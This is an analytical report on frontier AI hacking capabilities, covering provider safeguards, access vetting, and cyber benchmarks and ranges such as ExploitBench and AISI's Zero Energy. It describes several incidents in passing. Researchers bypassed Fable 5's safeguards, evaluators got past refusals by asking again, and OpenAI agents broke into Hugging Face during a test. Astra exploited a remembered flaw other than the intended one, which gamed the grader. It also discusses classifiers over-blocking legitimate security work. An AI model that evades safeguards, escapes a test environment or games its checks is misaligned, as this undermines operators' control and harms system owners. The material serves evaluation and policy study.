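Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories. The first is prohibited work, which helps attackers far more than defenders, such as creating ransomware. The second, "high-risk dual use", covers normal professional work that imitates an attack, including exploit development. Fable 5 blocks this too. The third, "low-risk dual use", includes finding flaws that other models or tools can already find. The classifiers allow many of these requests but block a large fraction. The fourth, benign work such as fixing known flaws, is supposed to pass.

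Some of the wrongful blocking is deliberate, because Anthropic sets the classifiers to stop requests that are probably harmless so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It calls this zone a "safety margin" and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

Amazon researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code that demonstrated an exploit. This led to the government's restrictions. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes this as routine defensive work and reports that weaker models found the same flaws, but the government evidently took it more seriously. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding.

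At launch, Anthropic reported that these safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks, as The Hacker News (2026) pointed out, so it is an upper limit on how often they interrupt legitimate work. But it covers all sessions, and most people use Fable 5 for things other than security. If one session in twenty involved security work, the safeguards could be interrupting nearly all of it. Defenders would need to know the share of legitimate security requests that the classifiers block, which neither the 5% figure nor OpenAI's refusal rates measure.

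One outside tester found that Fable 5 did not comply with any harmful single-message requests about planning attacks, developing exploits or evading defences, even when the tester used 30 publicly known methods for getting past safeguards. This result isn't comparable with OpenAI's refusal rate for Astra because the requests and test conditions were different.

OpenAI warned before release that Astra's safeguards would create more friction than it ultimately wanted. The checks could stop legitimate defensive work, and even long tasks with no obvious connection to security. OpenAI also said it would later extend access for advanced security work to Daybreak Blue, but in late November Blue customers still had the standard safeguards on Astra.

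The line between allowed and blocked work can move quickly from one model to the next. Anthropic allows all users of its later model, Fable 5.1, to look for vulnerabilities in source code, even though the model is better at hacking than Fable 5. Fable 5.1's safeguards make fewer mistakes than Fable 5's did at launch, but they still measurably reduce its performance. Kelly, writing for the software company Waxell, reports that Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of practical computer tasks, with its normal safeguards and 60.9% with the safeguards for vetted users.

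### One request under four rules

Suppose an independent researcher downloads a widely used open-source library and asks a model to look for flaws in it.

The US export rule doesn't restrict a researcher's use of a general-purpose model to search a software library for vulnerabilities, because the model isn't specially designed to produce or deliver intrusion software. If the model finds a vulnerability, the researcher can send the details to a maintainer abroad as vulnerability disclosure. The rule wouldn't restrict a thief making the same search either. But if the researcher built a dedicated tool for delivering test exploits and sent it to a colleague in a restricted country, they might need a licence, even if both of them only wanted to fix the library.

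The researcher also commits no offence under the Budapest Convention, because they are examining their own copy of public code, which needs nobody's permission, and they intend no crime. The thief probably hasn't committed an Article 6 offence yet either, because the model was not designed primarily for crime. That changes once the thief makes an exploit and intends to use it. The Convention therefore distinguishes the two correctly, but too late to protect anyone who runs the library.

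With vetted access, the answer depends on which company the person asks and when. At launch, Fable 5 might have helped the researcher find an easy flaw, but Anthropic aimed to block help with finding any flaw that other widely available models would miss. That standard is hard to apply, since nobody knows how difficult a flaw is to find until someone has found it. It also denies defenders help with the flaws they would find hardest to discover by other means. Fable 5.1 would let anyone search for flaws, including the thief. If the researcher then wanted to develop a full exploit to show that the flaw could be exploited, they would need Red Team Access or Daybreak Red. Neither is open to individual applicants, though the thief might get access if they worked for an approved firm.

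The EU Code does not settle whether a model should answer a request to find flaws in a popular software library. The provider has to consider what happens when thousands of people can make the same request, and a flaw in such a library could support a very large attack. But patching a popular library also protects the most people, so blocking these requests to reduce systemic risk would block some of the most valuable defensive work. The Code's definition of systemic risk also depends on scale, so a thief who used the model to break into one clinic through obscure software might do serious harm without coming near it.

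Of these approaches, only vetting could stop the thief before the search and still let the researcher carry on, which is probably why companies rely on it. It mainly harms honest people who lack credentials.

### The dispute over access

The case for restricting access to powerful models rests on the delay between finding a flaw and installing its patch. Attackers can exploit the flaw during that delay, and can sometimes work out what it is from the patch. Models now find flaws faster than people can deal with them, and Anthropic describes verifying, disclosing and patching as the bottleneck. Releasing a powerful model to everyone at once would let many more people find flaws but do little to help those who write and install patches. Giving defenders access first lets them clear some of the backlog before wider release.

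Critics of restriction can cite the same facts. Most defenders get no head start. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations will need the most advanced tools, but Glasswing had reached about 200 by June. A hospital or small software company outside the programme has to use weaker models to defend against the same attackers, and may have to wait for a larger company to find its flaws.

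Restricting access to models also affects competition between defenders. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access has joined talent, data and infrastructure as a source of advantage in security, and that two AI companies now help decide who has that advantage. A talented newcomer may lack the certificates, client references and compliance department that a large security firm can produce, and can lose customers while waiting for approval.

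There is a good argument for giving big software makers the model first. If Microsoft or the Linux Foundation fixes a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits, including people who would never have qualified for access. The argument is weaker for a bank that mostly protects its own systems, and it doesn't justify making a small testing firm wait for months.

Both companies have tried to reduce the effect by offering money and access levels for individuals. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organisations that help open-source maintainers, some of it specifically for patching. Such credits seem better targeted than wider access alone, because volunteers still have to fix each flaw that is accurately reported to them.

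Restricting a model for a short period seems justified when it is far ahead of anything else available and its partners maintain widely used software. The justification weakens as other models catch up, because the restriction then stops fewer attackers but still delays the same defenders. Judging whether attackers or defenders gain more overall requires evidence from real incidents.

Open-weight models limit how long any such restriction can work, because someone who runs a downloaded model has no account for a company to vet or close. The developer can forbid hacking in the licence, but a criminal will ignore it.

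In Anthropic's own tests after the Amazon report, weaker models found the same flaws as Fable 5. One was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese model family that began as an open-weight release. For flaws of that difficulty, blocking Fable 5 inconveniences honest users, while a determined attacker can use another model. In June 2026, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse.

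Export law may not help much either, because the US rules on intrusion software exempt software and technology that are already published. The EU Code can have an effect before release, when a provider that has signed it must decide whether the risk of publishing the parameters is acceptable. After release, criminal law still applies to anyone who uses the model to break into a system, but the police can enforce it only if they find the person responsible.

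## What do tests on single hacking tasks show?

The simplest way to measure a model's hacking ability is to give it one self-contained task and see whether it succeeds. AISI has tracked models this way for several years, and developers use similar scores as evidence when they apply their own thresholds. The best models now solve nearly all the tasks in several older tests, so evaluators have moved on to flaws in real software.

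### Capture-the-flag tasks

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a model gets access to a target system that contains a weakness and a hidden string of text, the "flag". The model has to find and exploit the weakness, then submit the flag. A submitted flag is either right or wrong, so nobody has to judge the quality of the work.

The score depends on how evaluators count repeated attempts. AISI averages the results of several attempts, usually five per task. OpenAI's CTF test gave credit if any of 12 attempts worked, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence on Anthropic's Mythos models. A model with a one-in-ten chance of solving a task would average 10% under AISI's method but have about a 72% chance of full credit under OpenAI's. OpenAI's method better reflects the situation of an attacker who can retry in private than that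 of one attacking a live network, where a failed attempt may alert someone.

AISI sorts its tasks into four levels by the experience a person would typically need to complete them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts the tasks at each level in the 70-task subset that AISI uses to compare models over time. The scores below come from a fuller set of 95 tasks.

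| Level | Typical human experience | Tasks in the subset | Best result by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical non-expert | Technical background, little security experience | 18 | Fully solved |
| Apprentice | 1 to 3 years | 25 | Fully solved |
| Practitioner | 3 to 10 years | 19 | 99% |
| Expert | 10 years or more | 8 | 71.4% |

No model could complete an expert task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. In a later AISI comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%, lower than its earlier 73%, as The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported. GPT-5.4 scored 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 48.6%.

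The gap between the top two models is within the margin of error. All four scores equal a whole number of successes out of 105, which is consistent with five attempts at each of 21 tasks. If AISI ran the test that way, GPT-5.5 led by three successes, and Mythos Preview's drop from 73% to 68.6% was a loss of about five.

Neither account explains the drop. AISI probably changed the set of tasks or ran the attempts again. The suite has changed in size, since AISI counted 96 tasks by July. A different version of the model is less likely to be the cause, because the newer version of Mythos Preview that AISI received after its April tests did better than the old one.

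Open-weight models are a few months behind. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February at all four levels. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering (working out how a program operates without its source code), but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

CTF suites are also becoming less useful for comparing models as scores approach the maximum. In Anthropic's runs of Cybench, a public set of CTF tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 89% of the tasks and Opus 4.6, released about three months later, solved all of them, according to results hugobowne collected in *Cybench*. OpenAI had retired its own CTF suite by the time it tested Astra because the scores were too close to the maximum to distinguish between models.

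Even a perfect CTF score doesn't measure everything a real intrusion requires. The designers make sure that each task has a weakness that leads to the flag, while a real intruder may spend weeks on a system with no usable flaw. Each task also tests only one skill, and most intrusions need many in sequence.

### How a time horizon works

A success rate says little about how demanding the tasks were. A time horizon tries to fix this by expressing ability as the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. METR developed the method for software tasks, and other researchers have since applied it to hacking. It works in four steps:

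1. Evaluators time human experts on each task, or ask experts to estimate the time.
2. They run the model on every task several times and record how often it succeeds.
3. They fit a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer.
4. They read off the task length at which the curve crosses a chosen success rate, such as 50% or 80%.

The usual curve is logistic, an S-shape that stays between 0 and 1:

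$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here *t* is the time the task takes a human, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply the chance of success falls each time the task length doubles. When *t* equals *h*, the exponent is zero and the formula gives a 50% chance of success.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and *β* is 1. The formula then gives these success rates:

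| Human time for the task | Model's success rate |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 88% |
| 30 minutes | 73% |
| 60 minutes | 50% |
| 120 minutes | 27% |

The curve crosses 80% at about 23 minutes, so the same model has a 60-minute horizon at 50% reliability and a 23-minute horizon at 80%. A steeper curve, with *β* at 2, would leave the 50% horizon at 60 minutes but raise the 80% horizon to 37 minutes.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses the 80% standard and gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of 16 minutes. On tasks like AISI's that take a human expert 16 minutes, the model would succeed four times in five. This doesn't mean that the model works for 16 minutes, or that it can do everything an expert can do in that time. Models fail at some tasks that people finish quickly and succeed easily at others that people find hard.

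### Doubling times

In November 2025, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Leaving out any single model gives a figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so the February estimate doesn't depend much on any one model.

At a 4.7-month doubling, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 94 minutes after a year:

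$$16 \times 2^{12/4.7} \approx 94$$

The November estimate would have given 45 minutes. AISI's method therefore produced two estimates three months apart that differ by a factor of two over one year.

The 94-minute figure illustrates the rate and is not a forecast, because an exponential curve summarises past results and future models may not follow it. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 almost immediately did much better than the trend, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were a one-off jump or the start of a faster trend. Sonnet 4.5 is also a slightly wrong starting point, because AISI fits the trend to the most capable models of each period and has since described Sonnet 4.5 as below the frontier in hacking.

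The measurements also have weaknesses. AISI timed people on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12 hours. These six matter most for measuring the longest horizons, but few people have been timed on them.

AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes), well below what a serious attacker could afford. It does this partly because, without the limit, the best models succeed so often that no horizon can be calculated. The method needs failures to show the task length at which the success rate starts to fall. Even with the limit, Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. For such models, the suite gives a lower bound on the horizon but very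 little information about the upper bound.

GPT-5.5's results also suggest that a task's length is an imperfect measure of its difficulty. The model almost never failed on AISI's longest tasks, yet it failed on nearly three in ten attempts at expert tasks. Some hacking problems apparently require an insight that comes quickly to an experienced person but that a model fails to produce.

### Do other groups find the same pace?

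Lyptus Research, an AI safety research firm, ran a similar study with 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. It found that the horizon had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At the 5.7-month rate, the horizon grows 4.3-fold in a year, compared with 5.9-fold at AISI's 4.7-month rate. The two results are fairly close, given how few models go into each fit. AISI puts METR's doubling time for general software tasks at 4.2 months over roughly the same period.

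The horizon estimates themselves agree much less well. Lyptus estimated horizons of roughly three hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both from February 2026, at a 50% success rate with two million tokens. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) estimated six minutes at the same success rate for the best models of June 2025, doubling about every five months. Continuing that trend to February 2026 gives about 18 minutes, about a tenth of Lyptus's figure.

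Models improved quickly in those eight months, but most of the tenfold gap probably comes from differences in how the tests were set up. Peters, for example, gave models only one attempt at each task. The token budget also matters: Lyptus's figure for GPT-5.3 Codex rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the budget was five times larger. A claim that "models can now do three-hour hacking tasks" therefore means little without the success rate, the token budget and the set of tasks. The doubling time is more trustworthy, because a bias that affects every model equally mostly cancels out.

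### Tests on flaws in real software

Academic groups have built larger tests from flaws that once existed in real programs. *CyberGym* (2025) collects 1,507 such flaws from 188 software projects. In its main task, a model gets the program's code and a written description of the flaw, and must produce an input that triggers it. The best systems scored about 20% in June 2025. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% and Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*.

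Epoch AI suspects that those scores are already close to the highest possible on CyberGym. It found that about 5% of the descriptions were too vague to identify the flaw, so even a perfect hacker would fall short of 100%.

Triggering a flaw also falls well short of exploiting it. Often the program just crashes, which gives an attacker no control. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) tried to measure the gap between the two. They took 41 known flaws in V8, the component that runs web page code in Chrome and several other browsers, and split exploitation into 16 achievements. The easiest is reaching the flawed code, and the hardest is running code of the attacker's choosing, which amounts to taking over the program. Automatic checks, rather than the model's own claims, determine which achievements it has reached.

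In May 2026, the eight publicly available models tested could routinely cause crashes. Of these, only GPT-5.5 ran its own code, on one of the 41 flaws and only with OpenAI's own agent software. Mythos Preview, which wasn't available to the public, ran its own code on 18. A test that counted crashes as success would have missed most of this difference.

Partial credit can instead make a model look more capable than it is. In a joint assessment with AISI, CAISI (2026) found that the Chinese model Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench but did not take over the program for any of the 41 flaws. The most capable models did so for 20 flaws on average.

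By September, Astra had scored 100% without its production safeguards, compared with 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI gives a model five attempts at each flaw and full credit if any attempt ends with the model running its own code. Astra therefore succeeded at least once on every flaw but may have failed on many individual attempts. The model also received the patch for each flaw, which shows where the mistake was. The test therefore resembles an attack on someone who hasn't installed an update and hardly measures the ability to find new flaws.

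*ExploitGym* (2026) is harder to score well on. It uses 898 software flaws from V8, the Linux kernel and ordinary programs, and gives no partial credit. On OpenAI's slightly smaller version, Astra solved 42.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 30.3%. The benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that perhaps 60% to 70% of the flaws in the original set can be exploited in the required way. If the same share holds for OpenAI's version, Astra solved around two-thirds of the exploitable flaws.

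OpenAI's agents were running ExploitGym when they broke into Hugging Face. The updated version that OpenAI used for Astra keeps the test environment offline throughout.

### Contamination

A test is contaminated when its answers were in the model's training data. The model may then score well by repeating those answers without solving the task.

OpenAI found a clear case in ExploitBench, whose flaws were already public. In one task, Astra received the description and patch for a flaw but failed to exploit it. It then recalled a different historical flaw in the same software and used that one to take control. ExploitBench grades what the attack achieved and apparently doesn't check which flaw it used. ExploitGym uses an AI judge to check for the intended flaw, but Lee and Brumley avoided AI judges in ExploitBench because such judges can be biased or wrong.

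OpenAI built its own version of ExploitBench to test Astra on material the model couldn't have memorised. This version has 20 serious V8 flaws disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 11.5%, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an article on the launch.

Memorisation can't explain all of Astra's fall from 100% to 39%, because the two scores measure different things. OpenAI describes the port's results as rates of running the model's own code, while the original score combines five attempts and gives credit for intermediate steps. The new flaws may also be harder, and 20 is a small sample. Comparing Astra with its predecessor is more informative because both models faced the same new flaws under the same scoring. Astra scored more than three times as high, so its improvement doesn't depend on having seen the old flaws.

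Astra also found and used two zero-days, which helped it succeed, although the test was meant to be about known flaws. OpenAI reported both zero-days to the maintainers.

Contamination matters less for attacks on unpatched software, because a model that has memorised how to exploit old flaws is still useful there. A contaminated score is misleading mainly as evidence about attacks on fully updated software.

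Evaluators can keep answers out of training data from the start by writing new material. SRE-Bench, which tests reverse engineering, uses 19 programs that its creators developed privately. But Astra solved 99.2% of the benchmark's challenges within four attempts, which leaves little room to measure further improvement.

### Irregular's tests

The security company Irregular's FrontierCyber suite gives a model current, off-the-shelf software or hardware and an objective that testers can verify, and the model must find its own way in. The suite uses no planted flaws or known answers. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Irregular also ran its Atomic Challenges, which are narrow tasks similar to CTFs, and CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to plan and carry out a multi-stage operation.

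| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |
| CyScenarioBench | 27% | 59% |
| Atomic, network attack simulation | 94% | 100% |
| Atomic, vulnerability research and exploitation | 85% | 100% |
| Atomic, evasion | 51% | 52% |

The FrontierCyber results cast some doubt on the difficulty labels. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Irregular assigns the labels by prediction, and people are evidently not very good at predicting how hard a challenge will be for a model. The Elite level seems to differ in kind from the others, but it contains only seven challenges.

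Tests on real software can also overstate a model's ability if the testers have weakened the software's defences. In one test, Astra took control of a process in a common browser, but Irregular had switched off the sandbox that normally contains such an attack. Against an ordinary installation, Astra would have needed a second exploit to escape the sandbox.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* presents scenario tests as a way to capture the uncertainty of a real operation and the way each step depends on the last, which isolated tasks miss. Scores on it were low until recently. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored zero, and Mythos 5 scored 36.7% in June 2026. Epoch AI compiled these figures, and Irregular confirmed that they were comparable between companies. Astra scored 59% in September.

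The evasion score barely changed between the two models. An intruder in a defended network has to avoid detection as well as exploit vulnerabilities, so this lack of progress could matter more than any of the gains in other scores. The result comes from only one company's test suite, though, and Irregular doesn't say in its summary how many of the 22 Atomic tasks involve evasion.

### Exploiting flaws and finding them

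Most of these tests measure exploitation. In a June 2026 review, Epoch AI examined separately whether Mythos Preview was better at exploiting flaws and whether it was better at finding them.

To compare models on exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was roughly three months ahead. The gap between the two models became visible once newer benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym were available. Some commentators had earlier concluded that the models were equally good, partly because several early comparisons used a weaker version of Mythos Preview and partly because both models scored close to the maximum on the older tests.

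The jump in exploitation seems real because it appears in tests from several organisations. The exact figure of seven months is much less certain, as its wide interval suggests.

Epoch AI knew of no public benchmark for finding vulnerabilities that was still hard enough to compare the best models, so it used counts of vulnerabilities from 21 notable organisations. The number of serious vulnerabilities was 142% above the 2025 average in April 2026 and 262% above it in May, just after selected defenders got access to Mythos Preview. But those defenders also had usage credits from Anthropic, and they might have found many of the same vulnerabilities by spending as much on an older model.

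Results from curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, give some support to this sceptical reading. Its maintainers had already scanned the code with several AI systems. Mythos Preview then found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. But this is only one project, and its code had been checked unusually thoroughly, so there may have been little left to find.

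Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview was very good at finding flaws, but that earlier models were too. Mythos Preview probably improved mainly by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws were serious. This helps a maintainer with hundreds of reports to read, even if the model finds about the same number of flaws on a fixed budget.

Later tests suggest a clearer gain with Astra. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has 22 targets, and all but one of the vulnerabilities involved are zero-days. Astra succeeded on ten targets and GPT-5.6 Sol on one. Both models attacked the same software, so the difference can't come from a surge in people searching more code. But success required exploiting a flaw as well as finding it, so GPT-5.6 Sol may have found flaws it couldn't exploit.

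Discovery is hard to measure separately from exploitation because a claimed discovery needs checking, whereas running an exploit shows whether it works. OpenAI had this problem with SEC-bench Pro, which tests whether models can find flaws in the engines that run web page code. The public grading software could not always distinguish the intended flaw from another one nearby, so OpenAI added an AI agent to investigate each answer. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) uses 920 real flaws to test whether models can find a flaw, demonstrate it and patch it. Separate scores for each stage would show whether new models are getting better at discovery itself, and whether they are improving as quickly at repair.

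## Can models carry out a whole attack on a simulated network?

A cyber range is a simulated network on which a person or a model can attempt a multi-step attack without harming anyone. Evaluators use ranges because a model that solves nearly every capture-the-flag task may still fail partway through a long operation. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a weakly defended company. By November, two OpenAI models had taken over a much better protected network.

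### What a range adds to single tasks

On a cyber range, a model has to find the machines on the network, choose which to attack, and use what it learns from one to attack the next. It also has to keep track of its plan for many hours.

Small chances of failure add up over a long attack. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, and a model has a 95% chance of completing each one but gets only one try. Its chance of finishing is

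$$0.95^{32} \approx 0.19$$

Now suppose the model can notice when a step fails and retry it once, with the same chance of success. It then completes each step 99.75% of the time and finishes the attack 92% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real steps differ in difficulty and a model that fails once will often fail again in the same way. But they show how much recovering from mistakes matters, and how much easier an attack becomes when failure has no consequences.

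Evaluators also count how many steps a model completes, which lets them compare models that never finish the attack. They can't tell from the count why a model stopped. AISI points out that the model may lack the hacking skill for the next step or be unable to sustain a long plan.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates a corporate network with about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from a first survey of the network to complete takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours for the whole attack.

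AISI reported in April that Mythos Preview finished the range in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps. A newer version of Mythos Preview that AISI received later finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10. By the summer, four publicly released closed models, whose makers keep the parameters private, had finished the range. CAISI reported that the best of them succeeded in 6 or 7 of 10 attempts.

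Cooling Tower, a second range, simulates an industrial site and focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the office-computing parts of the range and couldn't complete it, so its failure was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial systems. The newer version completed the range in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had done so.

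Several features make both ranges easier than a well-run company's network:

- The attack begins after the intruder has gained access to the network, so the ranges don't test how a model would get in.
- The designers planted vulnerabilities that lead to the goal, so a route always exists.
- Nobody watches for intruders, and no defensive software gets in the way.
- The model pays no penalty for actions that would set off alerts.

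For these reasons, AISI concluded from the first results only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access. It couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The finding is still important because many real organisations are weakly defended, as were the hospitals that had not installed the patch against WannaCry.

### How the token budget affects the result

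A token limit also makes a model look weaker than it is on a cyber range. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 40 times its usual limit for single tasks, but Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached that limit, and AISI expected it to get further with more tokens.

Recent models gain the most from a larger budget, so a fixed cap understates their ability more than that of older models. It can therefore also distort the measured rate of progress. In a later study of AI agents, AISI found that raising the caps changed how fast the best models appeared to improve.

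A real attacker can keep paying for tokens after an evaluator would have stopped. According to AISI, 100 million tokens cost about $85 at advertised prices for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. Many individuals could afford several attempts of that size, and a criminal group or an intelligence service could afford thousands.

### Zero Energy

In April, AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they couldn't distinguish between the best models. It then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, in consultation with the NCSC. AISI built Zero Energy with the US security company SpecterOps and spent five months designing, building and securing it. The NCSC reviewed its security design.

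AISI's technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), describes the aim as testing whether a model can find and exploit its own path through a network with no planted route. AISI therefore couldn't be sure in advance that the range had a solution.

The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026), the range has separate corporate, management and research areas. Its protections include a dedicated computer for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection (software that detects and blocks malicious activity on each machine). The models started with a connection to the network but no account on it. AISI told them only their goal, to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research area.

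AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced the results on 1 December.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure problem ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. OpenAI released the two models less than three months apart, but the newer one needed a little over a third of its predecessor's median time and about 40% of the cost.

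AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

The models also worked in ways AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. This is good evidence of problem-solving, because the network was new and its designers had not written a solution that a model could have memorised.

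### Which limits overstate the danger?

A setup error in AISI's range let the models reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines, so the result overstates their ability to break into a company from outside. The test came closer to measuring what an intruder can do with an existing foothold, which is also where The Last Ones begins. The later stages were still hard, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

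The models also ran without OpenAI's cyber safeguards, because AISI wanted to measure their underlying capabilities. The result overstates what an ordinary customer could do with the public product. It is a better guide to what someone could do after stealing the model or bypassing its safeguards.

The most important limit is probably that no person or AI system investigated alerts or disconnected compromised machines, although the endpoint protection worked automatically. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra lasted more than 15 hours, which would give an alert security team a good chance to notice it, but the fastest run could fit into one night. The models might also behave more cautiously if detection had consequences, but GPT-6 Astra's lack of progress in Irregular's evasion tests is a reason to doubt they would stay hidden.

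The simulated network also lacked some technical protections. AISI turned off a set of Windows security features because they didn't work well on the simulated machines. The software also lacked updates from September 2026 onwards, although the tests of GPT-6.2 Astra took place in November. An organisation that installs updates promptly would be a harder target, but many are more than two months behind.

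These gaps left Zero Energy only partly hardened, which helps to reconcile AISI's result with Irregular's. Irregular's results included no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

The goal was also narrow. Taking control of the research systems is a serious compromise, but the models didn't have to find valuable data, remove it unnoticed or disrupt the company's work. An attacker with administrative control would often find these steps easier than the earlier ones, so the narrow goal seems a less important limitation than the lack of defenders.

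### Which limits understate it?

AISI thinks the models could get better results with improved scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and keep track of its work), a larger budget, or a human to steer them. The human could be especially useful when a model has spent hours on an unpromising idea. A larger budget can't raise GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on this range, which is already 12 out of 12, but it could help on a harder one.

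The size and tidiness of the network could bias the result in either direction. Zero Energy is small and runs entirely on its own machines, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services to manage accounts and security, so this test does not show that the models can defeat those services. But the range also had no real employees to deceive and no forgotten old systems, both of which often help intruders. A large company may have better security tools than Zero Energy but also far more places where staff have failed to use them.

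The result is strong evidence that the best models can get through a carefully built, unmonitored network on their own, but much weaker evidence that they could do so while a security team tried to stop them. In April, AISI said it planned ranges with real-time incident response, which would directly test models against active defenders.

So far AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, but it expects to test models from other developers.

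### What can ten or twelve attempts show?

Ten attempts are few, so the observed success rate may be far from the true one, meaning the rate the model would achieve over a very large number of attempts. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. One common formula, the Wilson interval, works fairly well for small samples:

$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

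Here *n* is the number of attempts, *p̂* is the share that succeeded, and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For Mythos Preview's first result, *n* is 10 and *p̂* is 0.3, so the interval runs from 11% to 60%. When every attempt succeeds, the upper end is 100% and the lower end simplifies to *n*/(*n* + *z*²). For 12 successes in 12 attempts, the lower end is 12/15.84, or about 76%.

| Range | Model | Successes | 95% interval for the true rate |
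|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 31% to 83% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 74% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 76% to 100% |

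The improvement from 3 successes to 6 on The Last Ones could easily be luck. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good and nine of their twenty attempts succeeded, chance would produce a gap of at least three successes about 37% of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which the earlier version could not, and this is stronger evidence that it was better.

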